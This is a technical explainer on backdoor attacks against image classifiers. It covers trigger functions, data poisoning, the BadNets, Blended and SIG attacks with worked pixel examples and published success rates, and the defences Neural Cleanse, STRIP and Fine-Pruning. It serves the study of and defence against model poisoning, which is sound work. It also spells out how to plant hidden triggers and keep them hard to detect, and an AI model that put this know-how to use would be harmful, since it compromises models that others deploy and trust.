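# Backdoor triggers in image classifiers: fixed patterns, image warps and learned trigger functions

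## What a backdoor trigger is, and two choices every attacker makes

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as digits, types of road sign or people's names. Developers train the network by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. A backdoor attack abuses this process so that the finished network behaves normally on ordinary pictures but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a picture has a certain feature, called the trigger.

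Some triggers are physical objects. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, rebuilt a face recogniser that mistakes anyone in a particular pair of sunglasses for one chosen person, and a traffic-sign detector that misreads any sign with a Post-it note stuck to it. Other triggers change the image's pixels, sometimes too slightly for a person to see. The research goes back to 2017, when Gu and colleagues published the BadNets attack, and researchers have developed many more triggers since. Six attacks are often compared with one another: Patched, Blended, SIG, ReFool, WaNet and LIRA.

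A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, the better-known way to fool a classifier. An adversarial example is a picture altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong, and the same alteration usually fails on other pictures. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish backdoors by the attacker's need to put one into the model first, after which the same trigger works on arbitrary pictures. Some attackers now compute their triggers with the tools of adversarial examples, which blurs the distinction a little, but a backdoor still requires tampering with the model.

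### Two conditions

Write f for the classifier, x for a clean image and y for its correct class. The attacker adds two things of their own. The trigger function T turns a clean image x into a triggered image T(x). The label map η (the Greek letter eta) takes the correct class y and returns the class the attacker wants instead. A classifier has a backdoor when

f(x) = y  and  f(T(x)) = η(y).

The first condition keeps the attack hidden, since anyone who tests the model on ordinary pictures sees ordinary results. The second is the attack itself. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses B for the trigger function and c for the label map, while *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses τ and η. In practice neither equation holds for every image, so researchers measure how often each one does.

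The trigger function T is a rule for changing images, and adding a sticker-like pattern is only one such rule. A simple example of an image x is a row of four grey pixels with brightness 100, 100, 200, 200 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). T takes these four numbers and returns four numbers. The residual, T(x) − x, is the new numbers minus the old ones. If T returned 100, 100, 200, 210, the residual would be 0, 0, 0, 10. The row is short enough to work through any of the six attacks by hand, and it contains two flat areas with an edge between them, which some triggers treat differently from flat areas.

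### How one training run produces both behaviours

The most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker replaces some of the labelled examples (x, y) with (T(x), η(y)), where T(x) is the image with the trigger added and η(y) is the label the attacker chooses. Someone then trains a network on the mixture of poisoned and unchanged examples.

No special training is necessary. A training procedure searches for weights θ that make the total loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the label. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split that total in two to show what happens:

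minimise over θ:  Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(T(x)), η(y)) over the poisoned ones.

Reducing each sum trains the network to meet the corresponding condition. The trainer sees one dataset and one loss, and may not know that the dataset has two parts.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training data. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped a nine-pixel square into the bottom right corner of 600 out of 50,000 training digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and relabelled all 600 as "7". The network they trained on this data classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for a network without a backdoor. It classified 99.86% of test digits stamped with the square as "7".

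A network can learn both the normal task and the backdoor partly because it has spare capacity. Following an observation by Gu's group, Liu and colleagues found that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. They also built a backdoored network in which both behaviours used the same neurons, showing that this separation is not essential.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general account. It treats the training set as a mixture of clean and triggered images, with triggered images making up a share ρ. At any point in the space of possible images, the best a model can do is average the two populations' labels, weighted by how common each population is there. A trigger therefore works if it moves images to places where clean images hardly ever occur. If ρ is 10%, for example, the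 attacker's label gets about 92% of the weight where triggered images are a hundred times as dense as clean ones, but about 0.1% where clean images are a hundred times as dense as triggered ones.

The same researchers derive from this set-up three factors that together decide the result: the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. For a trigger of fixed size, the best direction is the one in which clean data thins out fastest. If the clean data fills only a thin slice of the space, an arbitrarily small trigger that moves images out of that slice can be enough, which partly explains why invisible triggers work. The theorems cover a two-class problem and a constant trigger, which adds the same numbers to every image. They don't cover triggers that bend the image or adapt to it, though the intuition probably carries over.

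### Measures and label settings

Researchers describe most experiments with three numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's intended class. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on images without a trigger, and it is most informative when compared with the accuracy of a similar model with no backdoor. The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training set that carries the trigger. In the digit example, the attack success rate was 99.86%, clean accuracy was 98.86% and the poisoning rate was 1.2%.

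Success rates from different papers are not always directly comparable. Guo and colleagues exclude test images of the target class, because if the target is "7", a triggered "7" that the model reads as "7" is not evidence that the attack worked. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that averages over all test images. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 0% on the first definition and 10% on the second. The gap shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%, but it matters when a defence has made the rate low.

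The attacker also chooses whether to change the labels. In a *dirty-label* attack, the attacker relabels the poisoned pictures as the target class, as in the digit example. However faint the trigger, a person who checks pictures against labels can find the mismatch, such as a 3 labeled "7". In a *clean-label* attack, the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. For an attack on a single target class, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to that class and hopes the network will learn to treat the trigger as a sign of the class.

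In a clean-label attack, the network is less likely to learn the trigger, because it can learn the class from its genuine features instead. Turner and colleagues, the first to explore such attacks, altered the pictures beforehand to weaken those features, according to *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The poisoning rate is also a misleading guide to effort in clean-label attacks. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs, has ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each, so an attacker who puts the trigger on half the pictures of one class reports a poisoning rate of only 5%. For this reason, Guo and colleagues define a separate ratio for each class.

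The last setting is the label map η. An *all-to-one* attack sends every class to the same target, so η(y) = t. An *all-to-all* attack sends each class to the next, so η(y) = y + 1, with the last class wrapping round to the first. All-to-all is more demanding for the network because it must still recognise the picture's original class to output the next one, whereas in an all-to-one attack it can ignore everything in the picture except the trigger.

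### Is the trigger function predefined or learned?

In the simplest attacks, the attacker chooses T before training, for example a particular patch in a particular corner. The attacker can design this *predefined* trigger without using a model or knowing anything about the network it will end up in. Other attackers use an optimisation procedure to find a *learned* trigger, testing T against a model and adjusting it to work better. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) observed in *LIRA* that most earlier attacks used trigger functions predefined by hand.

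Li and colleagues offer a formula that makes the distinction exact. They describe an attack as a search over a trigger t and model weights w for the smallest value of

R_s + λ₁ R_b + λ₂ R_p,

where R_s is the error rate on clean images, R_b the rate at which triggered images fail to reach the attacker's class, and R_p the rate at which a person or a machine can detect the triggered images. The two λs set how much each term counts. If the set of permitted triggers has one member, only the weights are left to find, and the trigger is predefined. If it has more than one, the trigger becomes part of the search. The attacker may then look for t and w together or one after the other.

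A predefined trigger can have adjustable settings, such as the size of a patch or the strength of an overlay. The trigger still counts as predefined if the attacker picks these settings by eye or by trying a few values. Some attacks are borderline, but most published ones are clearly either predefined or learned.

### Does the attacker need control of training?

Some attackers can only supply training examples, while others run the training or hand over a model they have already trained. Li and colleagues distinguish these three situations by what the victim gets from an outside source.

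| What the victim takes from outside | What the attacker controls | What the victim still controls |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training data | Everything, including the data once it arrives |
| Training on someone else's platform | The training data and the training schedule | The trained model and its use |
| A finished model | The data, the schedule and the model | The use of the model, and the model itself if the provider hands over its files |

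The first row describes a *data-only* attacker. Corallo and colleagues picture a malicious supplier to an organisation that outsources the collection, annotation or curation of its data. The supplier can alter a fraction of the examples before delivery but has no control over the training and does not know what kind of network the victim will use. Someone who posts a poisoned dataset online for others to download is in much the same position. The victim trains the network in the usual way and so plants the backdoor without knowing it.

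The other two rows describe the *training-control* attacker. In the scenario of Liu and colleagues, a customer sends a dataset and a description of the network to a cloud service and gets back a set of weights. The customer accepts the model if its accuracy on test pictures the service has never seen passes an agreed threshold, so a backdoored model needs to meet the first condition, f(x) = y, to be accepted. Otherwise the service can do nearly anything, such as add any number of poisoned images, change the learning rate or even set weights by hand. Guo and colleagues add that it can write a new loss function suited to the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran also assume an attacker who has total control of training and delivers a finished model for customers to deploy as it is. Wang and colleagues, in the Neural Cleanse paper, note that the attacker could instead be a rogue employee, or a stranger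 who takes a public model, tampers with it and posts an "improved" version.

An attack that needs only poisoned data also works for an attacker who runs the training, but an attack that depends on an altered training procedure is useless to someone who can only supply pictures. Requiring control of training therefore reduces both the number of people who could carry out the attack and the number of victims they could reach. But it also makes the damage harder for the victim to look for, because the victim has no poisoned training set to search. Nguyen and Tran exclude all defences that filter training data because no defender can run them against an attacker who controls training.

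Whether the trigger is learned or chosen in advance is a separate question from whether the attacker controls training. Learning a trigger requires a model, which an attacker who trains the victim's model already has. An attacker who only supplies data can instead train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, learn the trigger against it and hope that the trigger also works on the victim's network. An attacker with full control of training can still use a trigger chosen in advance, as Nguyen and Tran do with WaNet.

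### Three early defences

A victim who receives a finished model can still examine it. Three defences from 2018 and 2019 need only the model and a modest number of clean images, and they became the standard tests for later attacks.

**Neural Cleanse**, by Wang and colleagues, treats each class in turn as the supposed target and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign all other pictures to it. Making a clean model label every cat, ship and truck a "horse" takes a large change to the pictures, but if the model has a backdoor to "horse", the trigger is enough. A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m with values between 0 and 1, and stamping it on an image x gives (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. On the four-pixel row, a mask of 0, 0, 0, 1 would leave three pixels unchanged and overwrite the fourth. The search minimises the classification error towards the supposed target plus a penalty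 on the sum of the mask values, while keeping the share of pictures that flip above 99%. The defender then takes the distance of each class's patch size from the median size, divides it by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances, and flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and the result exceeds 2. If the median size were 80 and the median distance 10, a class with a patch of size 20 would score about 4. In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2, although the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. The method depends on the trigger working on pictures of nearly every class and being one that a small patch can imitate.

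**STRIP** checks incoming pictures while the classifier is in use. The defender makes many copies of a picture, blends a different clean picture into each and runs them all through the model. The predictions for an ordinary picture vary because each blend looks different. A triggered picture tends to get the same prediction each time because the trigger survives the blending and still determines the output. Gao and colleagues score a picture by the model's average uncertainty on the blends, rather than by how much the predictions vary between them. They compute the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ for each copy, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i, and average over the copies. A score near zero means the model gave almost all the probability to one class on every blend, which suggests a trigger. The defender sets the cut-off using only clean pictures, for instance so that 1% of them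 raise a false alarm. With 100 copies and that cut-off, STRIP missed no triggered pictures on CIFAR-10 or on a set of German traffic signs, and missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. STRIP is weaker against triggers whose effect depends on what else is in the picture, as in an all-to-all attack or one that works only on certain classes, because blending can then change the prediction. Gao and colleagues put such triggers outside their threat model and concede that STRIP appears ineffective against them if the defender has no triggered samples to study.

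**Fine-Pruning** tries to remove the backdoor without finding the trigger. Liu and colleagues run clean pictures through the network, measure each neuron's average activity in the last convolutional layer, and delete neurons from the least active upwards until accuracy starts to fall. The first neurons deleted respond to neither clean pictures nor the trigger. The next respond only to the trigger, so deleting them removes the backdoor. An attacker who expects this can make the same neurons handle both clean pictures and the trigger, so the defender then fine-tunes the network, training it briefly on clean data to change those shared neurons. Fine-tuning alone often fails because clean data doesn't correct neurons that stay inactive on it. In the sunglasses attack, pruning and fine-tuning together cut the success rate from 100% to 0% without reducing clean accuracy. In the Post-it attack,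 where any wrong answer counted as a success, the rate fell only from 99% to 29%. Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, tried Fine-Pruning on their own traffic-sign classifier and reported that the classifier's performance dropped rapidly.

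## Patched and Blended: one pattern chosen in advance

Patched and Blended, the two oldest of the six attacks, each use a single pattern that the attacker chooses before training and adds to every image. In Patched, the pattern is a small sticker that covers part of the picture. In Blended, it is a second image laid faintly over the whole picture, like a watermark.

"Patched" is a label from later comparisons. When Nguyen and Tran test WaNet against earlier work, they use it for attacks in the style of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The label describes what the trigger looks like, not how it was made. In their sample images, Nguyen and Tran also apply it to a 2018 attack whose patch, according to Li and colleagues, is optimised against a model. In what follows, Patched means only the original kind of attack, which uses a patch fixed in advance.

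### The patch formula

Gu and colleagues describe the trigger only in words and pictures, but masked replacement, the formula that Neural Cleanse uses for its candidate patches, captures it:

T(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here t is the pattern and m is a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a four-pixel row is 100, 100, 200, 200, the mask is 0, 0, 0, 1, and the patch is white, with brightness 255. The result is 100, 100, 200, 255, and the residual is 0, 0, 0, 55. If the last pixel had been 30, the residual there would have been 225, so the residual varies between images even though the patch looks the same on all of them.

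### BadNets on digits and road signs

The first experiments used the MNIST digits and a small network that classified 99.5% of them correctly when trained on clean data. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which Gu and colleagues had checked was dark in every clean image. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger and a wrong label to each copy, and put the copies in the training set alongside the originals.

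*BadNets* tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single pixel. At most 0.09% of triggered digits were not classified as the attacker's digit, and the error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean data. An all-to-all version succeeded on more than 99% of triggered digits and had a clean error of 0.48%, against 0.50% for the clean network. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. That rate is high by later standards. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists 10%, 30% and 50% as the rates used in *BadNets* and tests no rate above 2%.

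In a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 American images to train a detector that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car's camera and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed on the lower part of the sign. In the targeted version of the attack, they labeled stop signs with the trigger as "speed limit".

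| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs | Average accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The bomb network recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honest network. The averages don't show this drop, but a customer who tested each class separately would have had reason to investigate.

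A second version of the attack gave signs with the trigger a random wrong label. That network's accuracy fell to 1.3% when the yellow square was present. The accuracy of the network trained on clean data was 82.0% on signs with the same square, so the sticker alone explains very little of the drop. Gu and colleagues give no poisoning rate for any of the traffic-sign attacks, so these results can't show how much tampered data such an attack needs.

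They also tested the trigger on a real stop sign near their office. They stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on the sign and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The note worked even though the trigger in the training images was a digital square pasted at a fixed angle. But this was only one sign, so the test doesn't show how often the attack would succeed on the road.

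### Does the backdoor survive retraining?

People often download a trained network and adapt it to a new task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network that sorted American traffic signs into three classes and adapted it to sort Swedish signs into five. They kept the early layers, which pick out shapes and textures, and retrained the final three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

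The network adapted from the backdoored American one recognised 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, slightly more than the 72.7% recognised by a network adapted from an American one without a backdoor. With the trigger present, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6% and the second's to 70.2%. The backdoor had therefore partly survived, but it caused extra mistakes rather than the answer the attacker chose.

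The larger effect reported in the abstract, a 25% drop in accuracy, comes from an additional step. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in the American network that were active only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before handing the network over. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honestly trained network's, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. Only an attacker who has the finished model can do this, so the abstract's figure for transfer learning describes a training-control attack.

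Such an attacker would also need a way to get the model to users. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained networks, and found one model whose file did not match its published checksum, a short code used to check whether a file has changed. They suspected that someone had simply forgotten to record an update, but none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch.

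The basic BadNets attack needs much less access. Gu and colleagues framed it as an attack by a dishonest training service, and in some of the digit experiments they changed the step size and batch size to get training to converge. But the trigger itself requires only images and labels, and Li and colleagues say the attack is possible in all three of their scenarios, including the one where the victim gets only a dataset from outside.

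### Blended: a pattern over the whole picture

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a weaker attacker, who knows neither the victim's network nor the rest of the training data and can only add a small number of images to the training set. Their example was an insider on a company's data-collection team who wants a face recogniser to identify him as a colleague with access to more rooms.

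An image that people might inspect should not have an obvious sticker on it, so Chen and colleagues mixed the pattern into the whole picture:

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αt

The pattern's opacity, α, ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which leaves only the pattern. For example, if α is 0.2, the image row is 100, 100, 200, 200 and the pattern row is 255, 0, 255, 0, the first pixel becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. The other three become 80, 211 and 160.

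| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image x | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Pattern t | 255 | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blended image T(x) | 131 | 80 | 211 | 160 |
| Residual T(x) − x | 31 | −20 | 11 | −40 |

The pattern has the same value at pixels 1 and 3, but the residual is 31 at one and 11 at the other. Rearranging the formula gives a residual of α(t − x), which depends on the image as well as the pattern. An entirely black row would have given residuals of 51, 0, 51, 0.

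Blended uses the same t and the same α for every image, so its trigger is not sample-specific, even though no two photographs get the same residual. A trigger is sample-specific when its content is computed from the image. Anyone who has the clean image and knows α can recover Blended's pattern by dividing the residual by α and adding x. For the first pixel this gives 31 / 0.2 + 100 = 255, and the same calculation on any other photograph returns the same pattern, apart from rounding. The patch is not sample-specific either, because one fixed t accounts for all of its triggered images.

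### How few images it took

Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They trained a face recogniser called DeepID, which identified 97.83% of clean test faces when its training data was not poisoned. They tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random coloured pixels. For each attack, they blended the pattern into some faces from outside the training set, labelled all these images as one target person and added them to the training set. They counted the attack as successful on a triggered face only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%.

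They also distinguished the pattern's opacity in training from its opacity at test time, which the formula treats as a single value. Someone may see the poisoned training images, so the attacker wants the pattern to be faint in them. At test time, the attacker may be able to use a stronger version. The table gives success rates for one training opacity per pattern.

| Pattern and opacity in training | Poisoned images | Success at 10% test opacity | At 20% | At 50% |
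|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 2% | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty, 2% | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Random pixels, 20% | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random pixels, 20% | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 99.97% |

In the first row, the cartoon's 2% opacity means that no pixel can change by more than about 5 steps out of 255, yet 115 such images were enough to create a backdoor that a stronger version of the same cartoon triggered 83% of the time. The random pattern had to be more opaque in training, but Chen and colleagues judged it hard to notice even at 20%, whereas the cartoon at 20% clearly looked like a watermark. Their judgement was generous, since viewers whom Nguyen and Tran had told about the method rarely missed a blended image. Accuracy on clean faces stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images and dropped to 95.6% in the worst case with 1,154.

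The 115 poisoned images are only about 0.02% of the dataset, but they would make up roughly a fifth of the target person's pictures if that person had an average number, which was fewer than 500. Someone reviewing those pictures would find poisoned ones quickly.

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract a success rate above 90% with "only around 50 poisoning samples". That figure comes from experiments in which the trigger was a pair of glasses, so it does not describe Blended either. Pasting glasses onto a face is also masked replacement, with the mask covering the frame and lenses. With a medium-sized pair, 57 images gave a success rate of about 90%.

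The glasses also led to a version that combines the two methods:

T(x) = (1 − αm)·x + αm·t

This is Blended when the mask m covers the whole picture, and the patch when α is 1. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.2 for the training images, which made the glasses hard to see, and to 1 for the test, which is equivalent to wearing them. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were again enough for a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed reading glasses, the same number of images gave a rate of 7.25%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to area, since sunglasses cover more of the face than thin frames do.

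They then tried real glasses on five friends, photographing each friend from five angles in each pair. To test one friend, they trained on photographs of the other four together with digitally edited faces, and found that the attack needed both kinds of image. With sunglasses, two of the five friends passed as the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned images. The other three never did, even with 200. The attack was harder still with reading glasses. These results are more informative than the single Post-it photograph and make the attack look less effective, since a physical trigger that works for one person may be unreliable for another.

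### Why a constant pattern is easy to learn

In these attacks, every poisoned image has the same pattern and the attacker's label. In the digit experiments, the training set contains the same handwritten 3 with two different labels. The two copies differ only in the trigger, so detecting it is the simplest way for the network to reduce the loss.

A simple detector can pick out the pattern in the four-pixel row. It adds pixels 1 and 3 and subtracts pixels 2 and 4, which gives 100 − 100 + 200 − 200 = 0 for the clean row and 131 − 80 + 211 − 160 = 102 for the blended row. The pattern alone would give 510. Because blending only scales and adds, the reading for any blended image is 0.8 times the clean reading plus 102 (0.2 × 510). Neighbouring pixels are similar in most photographs, so the clean reading is close to zero and a reading near 102 suggests the pattern is present, whatever the photograph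 shows. At 50% opacity the pattern would contribute 255, which fits the finding that a backdoor learned from faint patterns responds more reliably to strong ones.

A convolutional network, the standard type for images, begins with a layer of such weighted sums, called filters. Gu and colleagues found some first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger in their backdoored digit networks, but none in the traffic-sign networks, where the sticker appears at many sizes and angles. The trigger-only neurons that they amplified in the Swedish experiment were instead in the last convolutional layer. The network had apparently built a sticker detector from simpler parts, much as it would for any other object.

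Neither attack needs a special training procedure. In Li and colleagues' formula R_s + λ₁R_b + λ₂R_p, λ₂ is zero for both attacks because the attacker has already decided how visible the trigger will be. λ₁ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, which is the relative weight the two groups get in ordinary training.

But networks don't always learn a constant pattern. Abad and colleagues trained thousands of networks with square patches of different sizes, colours and positions, poisoning between 0.5% and 2% of the data. Black patches in the corners of MNIST digits mostly failed, because the background there is already black, so the patch changes almost nothing. This agrees with the statistical account by Wang, Kundu and colleagues, in which a trigger works by moving images to places where clean images hardly ever occur, as a bright pixel does in a corner that is always dark. Patch size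 also mattered. In one case, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate from 40% to over 90%.

How the victim trains the network also affects how well it learns the backdoor. Abad and colleagues started from pretrained networks and kept most layers fixed, which leaves fewer weights free to learn the trigger. AlexNet, an older network, hardly learned the backdoor until they let more of its layers change. They suspected the cause was AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, but said they were not certain.

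Chen and colleagues had seen mixed results when they retrained only the last layer of another face recogniser, VGG-Face. The Hello Kitty attack needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach a 92.7% success rate, while 230 had achieved 95.7% on DeepID at the same opacities. The random pattern needed fewer images than on DeepID, reaching 99.9% with 11. A victim who builds on clean, ready-made layers can't count on them for protection, because that depends on whether the layers happen to respond to the pattern.

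### What the defender can look for

Because the pattern t is the same in every poisoned image, it is easy for a network to learn, but a defender who recovers it has the trigger for every image. For a patch, the true trigger is among the candidates that Neural Cleanse searches. Li and colleagues note that many defences depend on all poisoned images sharing one trigger, including those that reconstruct the trigger and those that look for the part of an image that determined the prediction. Abad and colleagues illustrate the second approach with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most influence a prediction. On clean images, the maps looked alike for networks with and without a backdoor. When a black square was in the top left corner, the backdoored network's map shifted towards it.

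A blended pattern is also constant, but it is harder for such methods to detect. It covers the whole picture, so a heat map has no single corner to shift to. The Neural Cleanse formula can represent it exactly only with a mask equal to α at every pixel. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a 20% blend has a mask total of about 205, compared with 9 for a three-by-three patch, and Neural Cleanse flags unusually small totals. A smaller mask may imitate the blend well enough to flip the predictions, but this is not guaranteed.

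A defender who suspects a particular pattern could also test it quickly by feeding it to the network without a face behind it. When Chen and colleagues did this with the pattern used to poison a network, the network always returned the target person. Guessing is unlikely to help, because the other patterns and glasses they tried never triggered the backdoor.

### What the wrong labels expose

Lowering the trigger's opacity does not correct the label. A face blended with Hello Kitty at 2% opacity looks like a normal photograph, but it is still labeled with another person's name.

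How easily a reviewer can spot mislabelled pictures depends on the task. Anyone can see that a stop sign is not a speed-limit sign. With pictures of 1,283 people the reviewer doesn't know, they would have to compare each face with the others under the same name. An all-to-one attack makes this easier because all the mislabelled pictures are in one class and, in Chen and colleagues' experiments, they show many different people.

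Chen and colleagues tried or considered some automatic checks, but none of them compared the name with the face, which a human reviewer would do first. They argued that counting the pictures per person would not help because the counts were already very uneven. They also tried removing the 5% of images furthest from the average image, but this caught no poisoned pictures in the two attacks they tested it on, one of which used faintly blended glasses.

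A dishonest training service doesn't face this risk, because its customer never sees the poisoned data. The obvious next step for an attacker who controls only the data is to leave the labels correct, as SIG and ReFool do.

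## SIG and ReFool: predefined triggers with correct labels

A defender can find wrong labels by checking only a small share of the pictures. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 pictures they knew to be clean. They ran it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, 100 of which had a patch and a wrong label, and inspected the 300 pictures to whose labels the classifier gave the lowest probability. About 20 of these were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would probably have included one or none. Twenty mislabelled pictures with the same patch in the corner are enough to reveal an attack.

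SIG and ReFool are clean-label attacks. The attacker replaces some training examples (x, t) of the target class t with (T(x), t), where T adds the trigger, so the labels stay correct. Both attacks require access only to the training data. SIG's trigger is a faint pattern of light and dark stripes, and ReFool's looks like a reflection in a window.

### Why a correct label weakens the trigger

In a clean-label attack, the model can learn the label from the picture's genuine features instead of the trigger. If the target class is "bird", a real bird already has features that predict the label, whereas the trigger is the main feature that predicts it in a picture of a dog that the attacker has labelled "bird".

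Classifiers are usually trained with the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the label. A half-trained network might assign "bird" a probability of 0.95 for a real bird and 0.01 for a dog mislabelled "bird". Each training step raises the label's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.05 for the bird and 0.99 for the dog, so the dog has about twenty times as much influence on that score.

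Turner and colleagues ran the BadNets patch attack on CIFAR-10 with correctly labelled pictures only. Even when they poisoned 25% of the target class, or 1,250 pictures, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. With wrong labels, about 75 pictures had been enough.

A correctly labelled trigger has a second handicap. At test time it has to outweigh the features of a dog or a ship, which it never had to do in training. Another experiment by Turner and colleagues fits this explanation. They added random noise to the poisoned pictures before adding the patch. A little noise generally strengthened the attack because it made the pictures harder to classify without the patch, but a lot of noise weakened it. They suggest that if the patch appears only on training pictures with no clear content, the network learns a weak association between the patch and the label, which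 fails on normal pictures.

The attacker can't solve the problem by poisoning the whole target class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the class, the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every clean image of that class. According to the SIG paper, the network should treat the trigger as sufficient for the target class but not necessary.

The choice of pictures to poison also matters. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) points out that a dirty-label attacker can use pictures from any class, most of which look nothing like the target, while a clean-label attacker is limited to one class whose pictures tend to resemble each other. It proposes poisoning the pictures in that class that are hardest to learn. In its test on CIFAR-10, with SIG's trigger on 10% of the target class, the success rate was higher when the poisoned pictures were harder to learn. Turner and colleagues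 instead used a model to alter ordinary pictures so that they became harder to learn, an approach that later optimised attacks developed further. SIG uses neither method and relies on a pattern that is easy to detect and a large share of poisoned pictures.

### SIG: adding a wave

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's network and can alter only part of one class. The trigger function adds a fixed signal v to the picture:

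T(x) = x + v,  with  v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

Here i is the pixel's row, j is its column and m is the number of columns. The strength Δ is the largest change to any pixel, and the frequency f is the number of complete waves across the picture. Because i doesn't appear on the right-hand side, every row gets the same wave, which produces vertical stripes. In a colour picture, the same wave is added to all three channels.

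For the four-pixel row, m is 4 and the strength is 20. With one complete wave (f = 1), the sine takes the values 1, 0, −1 and 0.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image x | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Signal v | 20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Triggered image T(x) | 120 | 100 | 180 | 200 |

SIG's residual is v for every image, which makes it simpler than the residuals of the patch and Blended, which depend on the pixels underneath. It differs from v only where pixel values are clipped. If the first pixel were 245, adding 20 would give 265, which would be stored as 255, the maximum value, so the residual there would be 10.

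The wave changes each pixel by at most 20 steps out of 255, which is small, but it covers the whole image. If a filter multiplies each pixel by the sine's value at that point and sums the results, the trigger would add 320 to the total for each row of 32 pixels.

For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues instead used a ramp, v(i, j) = jΔ/m, that gets steadily brighter from left to right. On a digit 28 pixels wide, a ramp of strength 30 adds about 1 at the left edge and 30 at the right. They chose it because MNIST digits have an almost uniform dark background, where a slow change is hard for a person to see but easy for a network to detect. The ramp worked poorly on photographs of traffic signs, whose textures hide it, so they switched to the wave after tests confirmed this. The trigger is still predefined, because they adapted it to the data by judgement and a little trial. In later comparisons,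 "SIG" generally means the wave.

### How much poison SIG needed

On MNIST, Barni and colleagues added a ramp of strength 30 to 20%, 30% or 40% of one digit's roughly 6,000 training images. They also tried a stronger ramp at test time, as Chen and colleagues had done with Blended. The table gives success rates averaged over the other nine digits.

| Target digit | 20% poisoned, test strength 30 | 20%, strength 60 | 40%, strength 30 | 40%, strength 60 |
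|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 91% | 85% | 96% |
| 4 | 23% | 34% | 69% | 88% |
| 7 | 28% | 45% | 70% | 86% |
| 9 | 67% | 86% | 91% | 99% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97% throughout. With 20% of the target class poisoned, the attack worked more than three times as often when the target digit was 2 as when it was 4. Below 20%, the success rate fell quickly for all the target digits.

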